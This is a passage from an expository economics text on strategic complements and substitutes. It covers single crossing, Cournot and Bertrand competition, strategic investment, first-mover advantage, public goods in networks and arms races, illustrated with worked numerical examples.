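At an interior best reply the marginal return is zero, so the second term vanishes and the sign stays the same. Away from the best reply, the second term can reverse the sign. Milgrom and Roberts call supermodularity a cardinal concept for this reason, but their theorems depend only on which payoff is larger, so they apply to any game that becomes supermodular after an increasing transformation of its payoffs. One of their examples is Jennifer Reinganum's model of firms racing to patent an invention, which is supermodular in the logarithms of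 the payoffs but not in the payoffs themselves.

A positive payoff whose logarithm is supermodular is called log-supermodular. This version of the test is especially useful for price competition. If firm i has a constant unit cost c_i and faces demand D_i, the logarithm of its profit is ln(p_i − c_i) + ln D_i. Only the second term depends on rivals' prices, so the cross-partial with firm j's price is

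∂² ln D_i / ∂p_i∂p_j.

The elasticity of demand is the percentage fall in sales when a firm raises its own price by one per cent, and it equals −p_i · ∂ln D_i/∂p_i. The cross-partial is therefore nonnegative exactly when a rise in a rival's price does not increase the firm's elasticity of demand, meaning that it does not make the firm's customers more sensitive to the firm's own price.

Suppose two firms with no costs divide a fixed number of customers, and firm 1's share is

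s_1 = e^(−p_1) / (e^(−p_1) + e^(−p_2)).

Economists call this logit demand. Firm 1's elasticity is p_1(1 − s_1), which falls when a higher rival price raises firm 1's share. Log profits therefore pass the test, and firm 1's best reply rises from about 1.57 to about 2.56 when firm 2's price rises from 1 to 3. The profits themselves fail the test, because if firm 1 charges 3, its marginal return per customer falls from −0.20 to −0.27 as the rival's price rises from 1 to 1.5. Firm 1 is charging far too much in both cases, and it loses more by doing so when it has more customers. According to Milgrom and Roberts, linear demand is the only commonly studied form that passes the test on profits, whereas the log test also covers logit demand, constant elasticity of substitution and some others.

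### Single crossing

Trying one transformation after another is a haphazard way to classify a game. Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, found a condition that does not depend on the payoff scale at all. Increasing differences require the gain from a higher action to grow as the others' actions rise. The single-crossing property requires only that the gain never change from favourable to unfavourable. For any two actions x_i < x_i′, and any increase in the others' actions from x_-i to x_-i′:

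- if moving from x_i to x_i′ does not lower player i's payoff against x_-i, it does not lower it against x_-i′;
- if the move strictly raises the payoff against x_-i, it strictly raises it against x_-i′.

The earlier argument that best replies never fall, except by breaking a tie differently, also applies here because it used only the sign of the gain. Conversely, for a player who chooses one number, the condition must hold if best replies are to rise whatever subset of actions is available. If it fails for some pair of actions, a player limited to those two would respond in the wrong direction to an increase by others.

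The committee that decides by majority shows how single crossing can hold when increasing differences fails. A member's gain from voting yes was 1 when the other two were split and 0 otherwise. When the others move from a split to two yes votes, a strictly positive gain falls to zero, which violates the second requirement of single crossing. But suppose each member also gets 0.1 from being seen to support the proposal. The gain is then 0.1 when neither of the others votes yes, 1.1 when one does, and 0.1 when both do. It still rises and then falls, so increasing differences fails. But it is always positive, so single crossing holds, and every member votes yes whatever the others do.

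The property ignores the size of the gain, so it can hold even when the cross-partial is negative everywhere. Calciano gives the example x/t + t, where t is positive. Its cross-partial is −1/t², so a higher t makes increasing x less valuable, but never makes it unprofitable. The two activities are substitutes by the cardinal test but complements by the ordinal one. Calciano adds that they are also ordinal substitutes, and so in effect neutral.

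The same function shows that single crossing, unlike increasing differences, is not symmetric between the two variables. Raising t from 1 to 2 changes the function by 1 − x/2, which is positive when x is 1 and negative when x is 4. So single crossing fails for the choice of t as x varies, even though it holds for the choice of x as t varies.

Single crossing is more general than increasing differences but harder to use in practice. Vives and Vravosinos point out that it has no equivalent test in derivatives and that adding two payoffs can destroy it. Suppose a café is deciding whether to open on Sundays. It would take 300 if the café opposite stays closed and 150 if that café opens too, and its staff cost 200. Based on takings alone it would always open, and based on staff costs alone it would always stay closed, so each part satisfies single crossing. But the net gain from opening falls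 from +100 to −50 when the other café opens, so the sum violates it. Adding payoffs preserves increasing differences, because the cross-partials of a sum are the sums of the cross-partials.

The problem matters when players are uncertain about each other, because an expected payoff is a weighted sum of the payoffs in each possible case. A player's best reply may rise in every case considered separately and still fall when the player must choose before knowing which case applies. In *Aggregating the single crossing property*, Quah and Strulovici work out exactly when sums preserve the property and apply the result to games with private information.

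When players choose several things at once, we also need an ordinal version of the condition that each player's own choices reinforce each other. Milgrom and Shannon's version, quasi-supermodularity, can also be lost when payoffs are added. Amir and Rietzke show that it need not hold for both payoffs when we compare only two situations. Suppose a polluting monopolist chooses its output and its research, and emissions depend only on output. If its profit without any policy is quasi-supermodular, a research subsidy leads to at least as much output and research as an emissions tax does, whether or not profit remains quasi-supermodular after adding the subsidy or subtracting the tax.

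### The order of actions

Changing the units of an action, for example by recording prices in logarithms, does not affect the classification as long as higher actions remain higher. Reversing the order does. In the two-mine game, suppose we describe mine 2's action by the ore it leaves in the ground, y_2 = 12 − x_2, and continue to describe mine 1's by the ore it digs. The payoffs become

u_1 = x_1(y_2 − x_1) and u_2 = (12 − y_2)(y_2 − x_1).

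Both cross-partials are now +1. Mine 1 digs more when mine 2 leaves more in the ground, and mine 2 leaves more in the ground when mine 1 digs more. Neither mine's behaviour has changed, but the game is now one of strategic complements. Milgrom and Roberts credit this device to Vives, and it lets economists apply theorems about complements to two-player games of substitutes.

The reversal also changes the spillovers. Ore left in the ground by mine 2 benefits mine 1, while ore dug by mine 1 harms mine 2. If such a game has several equilibria, the best one for either player is therefore the worst for the other. Some theorems also need more than complementarity, such as those about changes that encourage every player to choose a higher action. They no longer apply to growth in demand, which makes both mines want to dig more, because digging more now means a higher action for mine 1 and a lower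 one for mine 2.

Reversing the order of one player's strategies changes the sign of both cross-partials between that player and the other. This cannot make the burglar and the police strategic complements, because their cross-partials of −1 and +1 only swap signs. It also fails for three mines, because at least two of them must be measured in the same direction and remain substitutes. With more players, whether relabelling works depends on the pattern of links between them.

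### An order chosen after the fact

Echenique (2001), in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities* (published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2004), asked how many games count as games of strategic complements if the analyst may choose any order on the combinations of all players' actions. The definition requires only that best replies rise in the chosen order and that any two combinations have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound in it. The order need not come from a ranking of each player's own actions.

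With this much freedom, every game with two or more pure equilibria has strategic complements. Suppose three cafés each decide whether to open on Sunday. Those that open split takings of 300 equally, and each pays 200 for staff. A café that opens alone gains 100, but it loses 50 if one other opens and 100 if both do. The decisions are strategic substitutes in the ordinary sense, and each of the three pure equilibria has exactly one café open.

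Suppose we rank "only the first café opens" below every other combination and "only the second café opens" above every other, and leave the remaining six unranked against each other. To check that best replies rise in this order, we need to compare only ranked pairs, and every such pair includes the bottom or the top combination. Both are equilibria, so each is the best reply to itself, and no other best reply can rank below the bottom or above the top. Best replies therefore rise, and the same construction works for any game with at least two equilibria.

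Games with one pure equilibrium must pass a stricter test. Suppose each player always has a single best reply and all players repeatedly switch to their best replies at the same time. Echenique proves that we can rank all combinations in a single line, with best replies rising, if and only if this process never returns to a combination it has left. In a finite game without such cycles, the process always reaches the equilibrium, and combinations that reach it in fewer steps rank higher. The two mines pass this test. The three mines fail it because the process can alternate between all of them digging nothing and all of them digging 6.

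Echenique also shows that almost every game with two players and two actions each either has no pure-strategy equilibrium, as in matching pennies, or is a game of strategic complements. The latter include some zero-sum games.

Echenique calls the theorem about multiple equilibria a negative result. A standard prediction for games of strategic complements is that rational play lies between the smallest and largest equilibria. In the constructed order, those two equilibria are the lowest and highest of all combinations, so the prediction excludes nothing. In the café example, it allows all eight combinations. The construction also can't help find equilibria, because the analyst must already know two to construct the order.

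Vives and Vravosinos reply that the scope of the theory depends on whether the order is part of the description of the game. If it is, many games do not have strategic complements. They accept that most games have strategic complements if the analyst can choose the order after finding the equilibria, but they think this is not very useful in practice. Fixing the order in advance makes the classification informative. If we agree beforehand that opening is the higher action, calling the cafés' decisions substitutes implies that no café becomes keener to open because another has opened, and a single café that did would refute the claim.

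Predictions about change also limit the choice of order. Suppose that higher demand moves a market from equilibrium A to equilibrium B, and we want an order in which higher demand raises every best reply and B is above A. Echenique shows that such an order may not exist. For some other combination of strategies, the best replies might be B before the change and A after it. The change must raise those best replies too, so A would also have to be above B, which is impossible.

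The prediction can be wide even when the order is natural. In the two depositors' game, both stay in the smallest equilibrium and both withdraw in the largest, so the interval between them again includes every outcome. Some games also have no single obvious order. Milgrom and Roberts obtain a supermodular game from a multi-period arms race by ordering each country's plans according to its stock of weapons rather than its investment in new ones.

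## Quantity and price competition between firms

Economists usually model an industry with few firms in one of two ways. In Cournot competition, which Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed in 1838, each firm chooses a quantity, and the price adjusts until buyers take everything on offer. In Bertrand competition, which Joseph Bertrand proposed as an alternative in 1883, each firm chooses a price and supplies whatever buyers order. The two mines compete in Cournot's way and the two shoe shops in Bertrand's. When goods compete and demand is linear, quantities are strategic substitutes and prices are strategic complements, as in these examples. This pattern fails often enough in other settings that each case needs checking.

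### Choosing quantities

Suppose firm i sells x_i units, all firms together sell X, and the price is P(X). If the firm's costs are C_i(x_i), its payoff is x_i·P(X) − C_i(x_i) and its marginal return is

P(X) + x_i·P′(X) − C_i′(x_i).

An extra unit brings in the price, lowers the price of all the units the firm already sells, and costs something to produce. Differentiating with respect to a rival's output gives the cross-partial

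P′(X) + x_i·P″(X).

The firm's costs drop out because they don't depend on the rival's output. The first term is negative because a rival's extra output lowers the price the firm would get for another unit. The second term reflects the change in how much another unit would lower the price of the firm's existing sales. If the demand curve gets flatter as output grows, another unit lowers that price by less, so P″ is positive and the second term counteracts the first.

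With linear demand, P(X) = a − bX, the second term is zero and the cross-partial is −b. If unit costs are constant, the second derivative in the firm's own output is −2b, so the slope of the best reply is −1/2. Rising unit costs weaken the response but keep it negative. For example, with b = 1 and costs of x_i²/2, the slope is −1/3. A mine's best reply depends only on its rivals' combined output, so the mine responds the same way to an extra tonne from any of them. When many mines adjust at once, they can overshoot the equilibrium.

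### Choosing prices

Suppose two neighbouring campsites have no running costs, and campsite i rents out 10 − 2p_i + p_j pitches a night when it charges p_i and its neighbour charges p_j. This is the shoe shops' game with 10 in place of 12, so the cross-partial is again +1. Campsite i's best reply is 2.5 + p_j/4, and in equilibrium both charge 10/3. Each rents out 6.67 pitches and earns 22.2 a night.

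The calculation extends to any number of firms. In the linear model from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, each rival's price has its own coefficient in a firm's demand, which is also the cross-partial of the firm's profit. The prices are therefore strategic complements as long as no two of the goods are used together, as shoes and polish are.

The sign depends on what the firms choose as well as on what buyers want. Suppose the campsites instead fix the number of pitches they offer and charge the price that fills them. Solving the two demand equations for prices gives p_1 = 10 − (2q_1 + q_2)/3, where q_1 and q_2 are the numbers of pitches. Campsite 1's payoff is q_1 times this price, and its cross-partial is −1/3, so the same campsites with the same guests now play a game of strategic substitutes. In equilibrium each offers 6 pitches at a price of 4 and earns 24. This is more than each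 earns under price competition, because a campsite that adds pitches pushes down its neighbour's price and so attracts fewer guests than it would if that price stayed the same.

It can be hard to tell whether firms are competing on quantity or price. In Bertrand's model, two firms with identical goods and no capacity limits undercut each other until the price equals cost. Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, add an earlier stage in which the firms produce their goods at the same time and then see each other's output. Under mild assumptions about demand, the only equilibrium outcome of this two-stage game is Cournot's.

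Suppose two mines have each dug 4 units and now compete on price, with total demand of 12 minus the price. At a price of 4, they sell everything. A mine that cut its price would have nothing more to sell. If it raised its price to p, buyers would first take the other mine's 4 units, leaving it sales of 8 − p and revenue of p(8 − p), which is highest at p = 4. So neither mine wants to change its price. The important decision was how much to dig, and those choices are strategic substitutes, even though an observer would see two firms setting prices.

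### Quantities as complements, prices as substitutes

With constant-elasticity demand, a price rise of 1 per cent always reduces total sales by about ε per cent, so P(X) = kX^(−1/ε) for some constant k. Write s_i for firm i's share of total output, x_i/X. The cross-partial for quantity competition becomes

(k/ε)·X^(−1/ε − 1)·[(1 + 1/ε)s_i − 1].

Only the square bracket can change sign, and it is positive when s_i is greater than ε/(1 + ε). A firm with a large enough share therefore wants to produce more when a rival expands. The rival's expansion moves the market to a flatter part of the demand curve, where extra output lowers the price less, and this matters more to a firm that already sells many units.

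A large firm and a small one in the same market can therefore have cross-partials of opposite signs, as the burglar and the police do. Suppose ε = 1 and k = 16, so the price is 16/X and the threshold share is one half. Firm 1 has a unit cost of 1 and firm 2 a unit cost of 3. In equilibrium, firm 1 produces 3 units, firm 2 produces 1, and the price is 4. If firm 2 increased its output by 21 per cent, from 1 to 1.21, firm 1's best reply would rise from 3 to 3.19. If firm 1 increased its output by the same percentage, from 3 to 3.63, firm 2's best reply would fall from 1 to 0.77.

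In the constant-elasticity example in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, identical firms' outputs are strategic complements near equilibrium only for a narrow range of ε. Each of n identical firms has a share of 1/n, which is above the threshold only if ε is less than 1/(n − 1). ε must also be greater than 1/n, because otherwise the firms could always earn more by cutting output further. The range is therefore 1/2 to 1 for two firms and 0.1 to about 0.11 for ten.

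Vives and Vravosinos call price competition between differentiated substitutes a classic supermodular game but warn that it has exceptions too. Some games that fail the test on profits pass the test on logarithms, but others fail both. Suppose two barbers have no costs and charge a whole number of pounds, up to 10. Each has 4 loyal customers who will pay any price up to 10. Another 6 people go to the cheaper barber, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

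| One barber's earnings | The other charges 4 | The other charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Charging 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Charging 10 | 40 | 40 |

If the other barber charges 4, winning the 6 shoppers would require a price of 3, which earns only 30. Charging the loyal customers 10 and giving up the shoppers earns more. If the other barber charges 6, a price of 5 wins everybody and earns 50. The best reply therefore falls from 10 to 5 when the rival's price rises from 4 to 6. Raising the price from 5 to 10 is profitable when the rival charges 4 but unprofitable when the rival charges 6. This violates single crossing, so no change to the payoff scale can make the game supermodular. The game also has no pure equilibrium, since a barber who is undercut always wants to undercut in turn or go back to 10.

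When a firm sells several products, its best-reply prices can rise with its rivals' prices even if its profit is not supermodular in its own prices. Vives and Vravosinos describe a multiproduct logit model in which neither a firm's profit nor the logarithm of its profit is supermodular in its own prices. Best replies in the model still rise with the other firms' prices, and there is exactly one equilibrium.

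### A price rise that reduces profit

*Multimarket Oligopoly* shows that a firm that can sell in two markets may be worse off when the price in one of them rises.

Suppose firms A and B choose quantities q_A and q_B in a shared market where the price is 200 − q_A − q_B. Each firm's total cost is half the square of its total output, so each extra unit costs more than the last. Firm A can also sell any amount in a second market at a fixed price, initially 50. Firm B cannot sell there.

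When the price in the second market is 50, A sells nothing there. Both firms sell 50 units in the shared market at a price of 100, and each earns 50 × 100 − 50²/2 = 3,750. The price in the second market then rises to 55. The middle column of the table shows what A would do if B's output stayed the same, and the last column shows the new equilibrium.

| | Second-market price 50 | Price 55, B's output unchanged | Price 55, B responds |
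|---|---|---|---|
| A's sales in the second market | 0 | 7.5 | 8 |
| A's sales in the shared market | 50 | 47.5 | 47 |
| B's sales in the shared market | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| Price in the shared market | 100 | 102.5 | 102 |
| A's profit | 3,750 | 3,768.75 | 3,721.50 |

Firm A expands in the second market until its marginal cost reaches 55. Because the same plant supplies both markets, A's marginal cost of serving the shared market also rises, and A sells less there. This raises B's marginal return, so B sells more. A would gain 18.75 if B did not respond, but B's response costs A 47.25, leaving it 28.50 worse off. B's profit rises from 3,750 to 3,901.50.

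A's gain is small because it sold nothing in the second market before the price rose. A firm that already sold a lot there would earn more on every unit, which could easily outweigh its loss in the shared market. Even A would come out ahead if the second-market price rose above about 61.6.

The result reverses if prices in the shared market are strategic complements. Suppose the firms set prices there, and each sells 125 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Their costs and the second market are unchanged. When the second-market price is 50, both firms charge 75, sell 50 units and earn 2,500. When it rises to 55, A's marginal cost increases, as before, and A raises its price in the shared market. B responds by raising its price from 75 to about 76. A's profit rises by 48.4, but would have risen by only 25 if B had kept its price at 75.

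*Strategic investment, multimarket interaction and competitive advantage* (Ritz, 2016) applies the idea to natural gas. Russia sends gas to Europe through pipelines that have no other use, while Qatar ships liquefied gas in tankers that can go to Europe or Asia. In the model, both countries first invest in capacity and then choose quantities. Russia builds more capacity than it otherwise would because it knows that Qatar can divert cargoes to Asia if European prices fall. Russia can therefore earn higher profits than Qatar despite much higher costs.

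The model also covers the period after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, when Japan needed more gas. In the short run, capacity is fixed, so each additional cargo for Asia is one fewer for Europe, which helps Russia. In the longer run, the extra demand can hurt Russia. If Qatar has strong pricing power in Asia and the extra demand strengthens it, Qatar builds more capacity and becomes a tougher competitor in Europe.

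Ritz also retells a case from the original paper. In the 1980s, Frontier Airlines expanded into new markets away from its Denver hub, and other airlines then began to compete more aggressively in Denver. Ritz argues that the new routes gave Frontier somewhere else to use its planes, so its competitors could expect it to give way. This fits the theory, but one airline's experience cannot rule out other reasons for its rivals' behaviour.

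### Investing before competing

Firm A would have earned more by staying out of the second market, provided that B knew it would. But if B expects A to stay out and sells 50 units, A can earn 18.75 more by selling in both markets, so a promise to stay out would not be credible. To convince B, A would need to do something visible and hard to undo, such as selling the trucks that serve the second market.

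The same reasoning applies to any investment that rivals can see before they choose prices or quantities. Let K be firm 1's investment and x_2 its rival's later choice. The total effect of more investment on firm 1's payoff is

∂u_1/∂K + (∂u_1/∂x_2)·(dx_2/dK).

The first term is the investment's direct benefit minus its cost. The second, called the strategic effect, is the spillover from the rival's action multiplied by the change in that action. Firm 1's own later action also changes, but a small change in it has no effect on profit because its marginal return is zero at the best reply.

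If the strategic effect is positive, the firm should invest more than it would if its rival could not see the investment, and less if the effect is negative. Fudenberg and Tirole (1984) named the four possible cases in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*. An investment makes a firm "tough" if it changes the firm's later behaviour in a way that hurts the rival, and "soft" if the change helps the rival.

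| | Later actions are strategic substitutes | Later actions are strategic complements |
|---|---|---|
| Investment makes the firm tough | Top dog: invest more | Puppy dog: invest less |
| Investment makes the firm soft | Lean and hungry look: invest less | Fat cat: invest more |

As an example of the top dog strategy, suppose that the price of ore is 15 minus the mines' combined output and that digging costs 3 a unit. In equilibrium, each mine digs 4 units and earns 16. Mine 1 can buy a conveyor that reduces its unit cost to 1.5. If mine 2 kept digging 4 units, the conveyor would add 6.56 to mine 1's profit. But if mine 2 knows about the conveyor, it digs only 3.5 units, and the conveyor adds 9. If the conveyor costs 8, mine 1 should buy it and make sure that mine 2 knows, because the purchase is profitable only if mine 2 digs less in response.

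The puppy dog is in the opposite position. Suppose campsite 1 spends 2 on cleaning for each pitch it lets, while its neighbour has no costs. In equilibrium, campsite 1 charges 4.4 and earns 11.52, while its neighbour charges 3.6. New washrooms would eliminate the cleaning cost and add 11.60 to campsite 1's profit if the neighbour kept charging 3.6. But campsite 1 would cut its price and the neighbour would respond by cutting its own, reducing the gain to 10.70, so campsite 1 should not build the washrooms if they cost 11.

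Advertising that wins a firm loyal customers can make it a "fat cat", with less reason to cut its price, so its rival can charge more too. Entering the second market raised firm A's marginal cost in the shared market, which made A a softer competitor there. When the firms chose quantities, A should have stayed out of the second market, a strategy called the "lean and hungry look". When they set prices, entry was worthwhile partly because it softened competition.

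These recommendations assume that the rival will be in the market whatever happens. If the firm wants to keep the rival out, a tough investment helps whether actions are substitutes or complements, because it lowers the rival's total profit. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy* illustrates the top dog strategy with a company that considers building a large compact-disc plant to keep Sony out of the market. In its fat cat example, a company builds a small plant so that Sony does not feel threatened.

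Rivals often invest too, so a firm's best investment depends on theirs. Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, find that cost-reducing investments are strategic substitutes in many standard models, whether the firms then compete in prices or in quantities. A rival's investment reduces the firm's sales, so the firm gains less from lowering its cost per unit. The rival's investment also tends to reduce the firm's margin on each unit.

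We can check this for the mines and the campsites. Let t_1 and t_2 be the reductions in the two firms' unit costs, and suppose we ignore the cost of achieving them. In the resulting equilibrium, mine 1 earns ((12 + 2t_1 − t_2)/3)², and the cross-partial of this profit with respect to t_1 and t_2 is −4/9. If both campsites start with the same small cleaning cost, their cross-partial is −56/225, or about −0.25. The campsites' investments are therefore strategic substitutes even though their prices are strategic complements.

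If a firm's own past cost reductions also make further ones more valuable, a leading firm has more reason to invest than a lagging one, and its lead can grow. Athey and Schmutzler prove this for more than two firms when the firms differ only in their accumulated investment, as long as investing does not cost the leader much more. They note several exceptions, including that a leader may have run out of easy improvements and that firms that look far enough ahead may behave differently. In some industries the investment is a price or quantity decision, as when a firm sells cheaply today to gain experience that will lower its costs. Such investments can be strategic complements if firms compete in prices.

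### Moving first or second

A firm can also commit itself by choosing its price or quantity before its rival does. Suppose one campsite prints its prices in a brochure and the other reads the brochure before setting its own. The second campsite will charge 2.5 + p_1/4, and the first knows this. Substituting that price into the first campsite's payoff gives p_1(12.5 − 1.75p_1), which is highest at a price of 3.57. The second campsite then charges 3.39.

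For the mines, let a be the price at which demand falls to zero, c the unit cost and b the slope of demand. Suppose a − c = 12 and b = 1. If the leader digs x_1 units, the follower digs 6 − x_1/2, so the leader's payoff is x_1(6 − x_1/2). The leader maximizes this by digging 6 units, and the follower then digs 3. Economists call this the Stackelberg outcome, after Heinrich von Stackelberg.

| | Leader | Follower | Each, if they move together |
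|---|---|---|---|
| Campsite's price | 3.57 | 3.39 | 3.33 |
| Campsite's profit | 22.3 | 23.0 | 22.2 |
| Mine's output | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Mine's profit | 18 | 9 | 16 |

Moving first does not hurt the leader in either market, because it could always choose its action from the simultaneous equilibrium and the follower would respond with its own equilibrium action. The leader does better by changing its action in the direction that makes the follower respond in a way that helps it. The leading campsite raises its price so that its neighbour will also charge more. The neighbour benefits from the higher price and can undercut it slightly, so it gains more than the leader does. The leading mine expands output so that the other mine will produce less, and the follower's profit falls from 16 to 9.

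Esther Gal-Or proved a general version in 1985, in *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages*. If two identical players move one after the other, the leader earns more than the follower when best replies slope downwards, and less when they slope upwards. Each mine would rather go first, because their best replies slope downwards. If both tried to lead by digging 6 units, the price would fall to cost and neither would earn anything. Each campsite would prefer the other to print its brochure first, although both do slightly better under either order than when they set prices at the same time.

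The assumption that the players are identical matters, because a firm with a large cost advantage can do slightly better by leading, even when prices are strategic complements. If campsite 2 had to pay 6.5 for each pitch it let and campsite 1 still had no costs, campsite 1 would earn 35.44 by leading and 35.37 by following.

A firm that cannot move first may get the same benefit if somebody else changes its incentives. Suppose the two mines are in different countries and sell all their ore to a third. If mine 1's government pays it a subsidy of 3 per unit, mine 1 digs 6 units and mine 2 digs 3, even though they choose at the same time. Mine 1's profit minus the subsidy is 18, the same as the leader's profit. If the campsites were also in different countries and had only foreign guests, campsite 1's government would do best with a tax of about 0.45 per pitch. The tax would raise campsite 1's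 price to the leader's 3.57, and its profit plus the tax revenue would be 22.3. James Brander and Barbara Spencer made the case for export subsidies under strategic substitutes in 1985. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed a year later that the best policy under strategic complements is an export tax, so a government that relied on the wrong model would make its own country poorer.

When firms compete repeatedly, whether prices or output are costly to change can matter more than which of the two the firms set. Vives and Vravosinos describe a model by Byoung Jun and Vives in which two firms compete indefinitely and pay a cost whenever they change either their output or their price. If changing prices is costly, a firm that raises its price today can expect its rival to charge more tomorrow, but if changing output is costly, a firm that expands today can expect its rival to produce less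 tomorrow. The second result holds even when the firms set prices, so prices that are strategic complements within each period can lead to strategic substitutes over time.

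## Public goods, arms races and contests

Among competing firms, the sign of the cross-partial depends largely on the shape of demand. In public-good games and arms races, it depends on whether each extra unit is worth less than the one before. In contests, it depends on which player is ahead.

### Public goods

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose player i contributes x_i at a cost of c per unit, and each unit that player j contributes is worth δ_ij as much to player i as one of i's own, where δ_ij lies between 0 and 1. Bervoets and colleagues use the payoff

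u_i = b(x_i + Σ_{j≠i} δ_ij·x_j) − c·x_i,

where the benefit b is increasing and concave. Player i's marginal return is b′ − c, and its derivative with respect to x_j is

δ_ij·b″ ≤ 0,

so contributions are strategic substitutes. A neighbour's contribution moves player i along the benefit curve to a flatter part, where another unit adds less.

The second derivative of player i's payoff with respect to i's own contribution is b″, so the slope of i's best reply to j's contribution is −δ_ij, whatever the exact shape of b. If a unit from j is worth half as much to i as a unit of i's own, i contributes half a unit less for each unit j contributes, until i contributes nothing.

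The flood wall used earlier to illustrate spillovers has δ_ij = 1 and a payoff of ln(1 + x_1 + x_2) − x_1/4. Each neighbour wants a wall of 3 units in total, so the best reply is 3 − x_2. If one neighbour adds a unit, the other builds one unit less and the wall is no higher, which economists call free riding. If the neighbours split the 3 units equally, each earns 1.01. Splitting a wall of 7 units would earn them 1.20 each, but neither has a reason to build beyond 3. With ten houses behind the wall, the equilibrium height is still 3, while the height that maximises their combined payoff is 39.

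The result depends on b being concave. Suppose instead that each household maintains its own stretch of embankment and water comes in at the lowest point. Everyone's protection equals the smallest contribution, so raising one's own stretch is worthwhile only if the others raise theirs. Jackson and Zenou (2012), in *Games on Networks*, discuss this "weakest-link" game alongside games of strategic substitutes, but contributions to it are strategic complements because its payoff has increasing differences, like that of the joint project whose output equals the smaller of two efforts.

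### Who contributes in a network

Many public goods reach only some people. In *Public goods in networks*, Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) study contributions that benefit only the contributor and their direct neighbors in the network. They find that every network has an equilibrium in which some people contribute and the rest free ride, and that in many networks all equilibria take this form.

Suppose four farmers can test a new seed and share the results with adjacent farms. The central farm borders the other three, which do not border each other. Payoffs are the same as for the flood wall, so each farmer wants 3 test plots in total on her own and adjacent land. There are two equilibria. Either the central farmer tests 3 plots and the others test none, or each outer farmer tests 3 and the central farmer tests none. The central and outer farmers cannot both test in equilibrium. For example,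 if the central farmer tested 1 plot, each outer farmer would test 2, and the central farmer, with 6 plots next door, would stop.

In equilibria of this kind, no two contributors are neighbours, and everyone who does not contribute has a neighbour who does. Graph theorists call such a set of contributors a maximal independent set. Total welfare depends on which farmers contribute. The four payoffs add up to 4.80 when the central farmer does the testing, but only 4.21 when the outer farmers do it, although they test three times as many plots. This fits Bramoullé and Kranton's finding that specialisation can benefit society when the contributors are linked to many others.

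They also find that a new link can reduce welfare. Suppose two such groups of four each have a central farmer who tests 3 plots, and the eight farmers' combined payoff is 9.59. A new road then lets the two central farmers share results. Each now has access to 6 plots, so one of them stops testing. Her three outer neighbours lose their only source of results and have to test 3 plots each. The combined payoff falls to 9.27, and no other equilibrium with the road gives a higher one.

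*Games Played on Networks*, a later survey by Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), points out that reversing the sign of the neighbours' effect turns the same linear best reply into a model of peer effects, such as pupils who study more when their friends do. Some models of crime contain both signs. Criminals' activities are substitutes because they compete for victims, but they are also complements if having active friends makes crime easier, as it may.

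### Arms races

In Milgrom and Roberts's one-period arms race, country i chooses a stock of weapons x_i and receives

u_i = B(x_i − x_j) − C(x_i).

B is the value of a lead over the rival and C is the cost of the weapons. The marginal return is B′(x_i − x_j) − C′(x_i), and the cross-partial is

−B″(x_i − x_j).

The cost drops out of the cross-partial, so it can have any shape. If B is concave, the cross-partial is nonnegative and the stocks are strategic complements, as in the arms race used earlier to illustrate spillovers.

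Concavity means that an extra weapon is most valuable to the country that is furthest behind. This is plausible if a small force can deter an attack, but less plausible if a country far behind would lose a war with or without one more tank. Hirshleifer proposed a formula in which success in a conflict depends on the difference between the two sides' resources and follows an S-shaped curve. Each extra unit of resources then adds more to a side's success than the last until the sides are equal, and less after that.

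For example, suppose B(d) = 100/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the country's lead. When the country is 2 units ahead, its marginal benefit from arming is about 10.5. If its rival adds one unit, this rises to 19.7, so the leader has more reason to arm. When the country is 1 unit behind and its rival adds one unit, its marginal benefit falls from 19.7 to 10.5. The cross-partial is therefore positive when the country is ahead and negative when it is behind.

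The best reply can then drop abruptly to zero. If weapons cost 15 per unit, a country's best reply is to hold about 1.5 units more than its rival, as long as the rival holds less than about 3.8. The country acquires 4.5 units against a rival with 3, but none against a rival with 4, because overtaking would cost more than it is worth.

### Stocks of weapons and yearly investment

In Milgrom and Roberts's multi-period arms race, a country's own choices reinforce each other when they are expressed as stocks of weapons but not as yearly investment, so the game is supermodular only in stocks.

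Suppose there are two years, no depreciation and no discounting, and both countries start without weapons. Let s_1 and s_2 be a country's stocks in the two years and r_1 and r_2 its rival's. The cost depends on how much the country builds each year, so its payoff is

B(s_1 − r_1) + B(s_2 − r_2) − C(s_1) − C(s_2 − s_1).

The cross-partial between a country's own two stocks is C″(s_2 − s_1), which is nonnegative if building faster costs more per unit. A country that plans a large stock next year then has reason to build some of it now. The cross-partials with the rival's stocks are −B″ in the same year and zero across years. With B concave and C convex, every condition for a supermodular game holds.

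The same plans can also be described by yearly investment, p in the first year and q in the second. The second-year stock is p + q, and the cross-partial between p and q is B″(p + q − r_2), which is negative if B is strictly concave. A tank built this year makes another one less necessary next year. The country's own investments are therefore substitutes for each other, so the game is not supermodular in investments.

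For example, let B(d) = 20d − d²/2 and C(I) = I²/2, where I is the number of weapons built in a year. In equilibrium, each country holds 40 weapons in the first year and 60 in the second. Suppose the rival builds 5 of its weapons a year early, so that it holds 45 and then 60. The country's best reply is to hold 42 and then 61. Its stock rises in both years, as the theory predicts, but its investment rises from 40 to 42 in the first year and falls from 20 to 19 in the second.

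### When hostility deters

Whether a threat provokes or deters an opponent also matters when leaders in a conflict choose between two actions. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) studies two countries that each act as a hawk, for example by sending troops to disputed territory, or as a dove. Country i's payoff falls by c_i if it acts as a hawk, rises by μ if it is a hawk facing a dove, and falls by d if it is a dove facing a hawk.

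A player gains μ − c_i by acting as a hawk rather than a dove if the opponent is a dove, and d − c_i if the opponent is a hawk. This gain changes by d − μ when the opponent switches from dove to hawk, so the actions are strategic complements if d exceeds μ and strategic substitutes if μ exceeds d.

| Gain from acting as a hawk, at a cost of 5 | Opponent is a dove | Opponent is a hawk |
|---|---|---|
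| Being caught out is the greater concern (d = 8, μ = 3) | −2 | +3 |
| Taking advantage is the greater concern (d = 3, μ = 8) | +3 | −2 |

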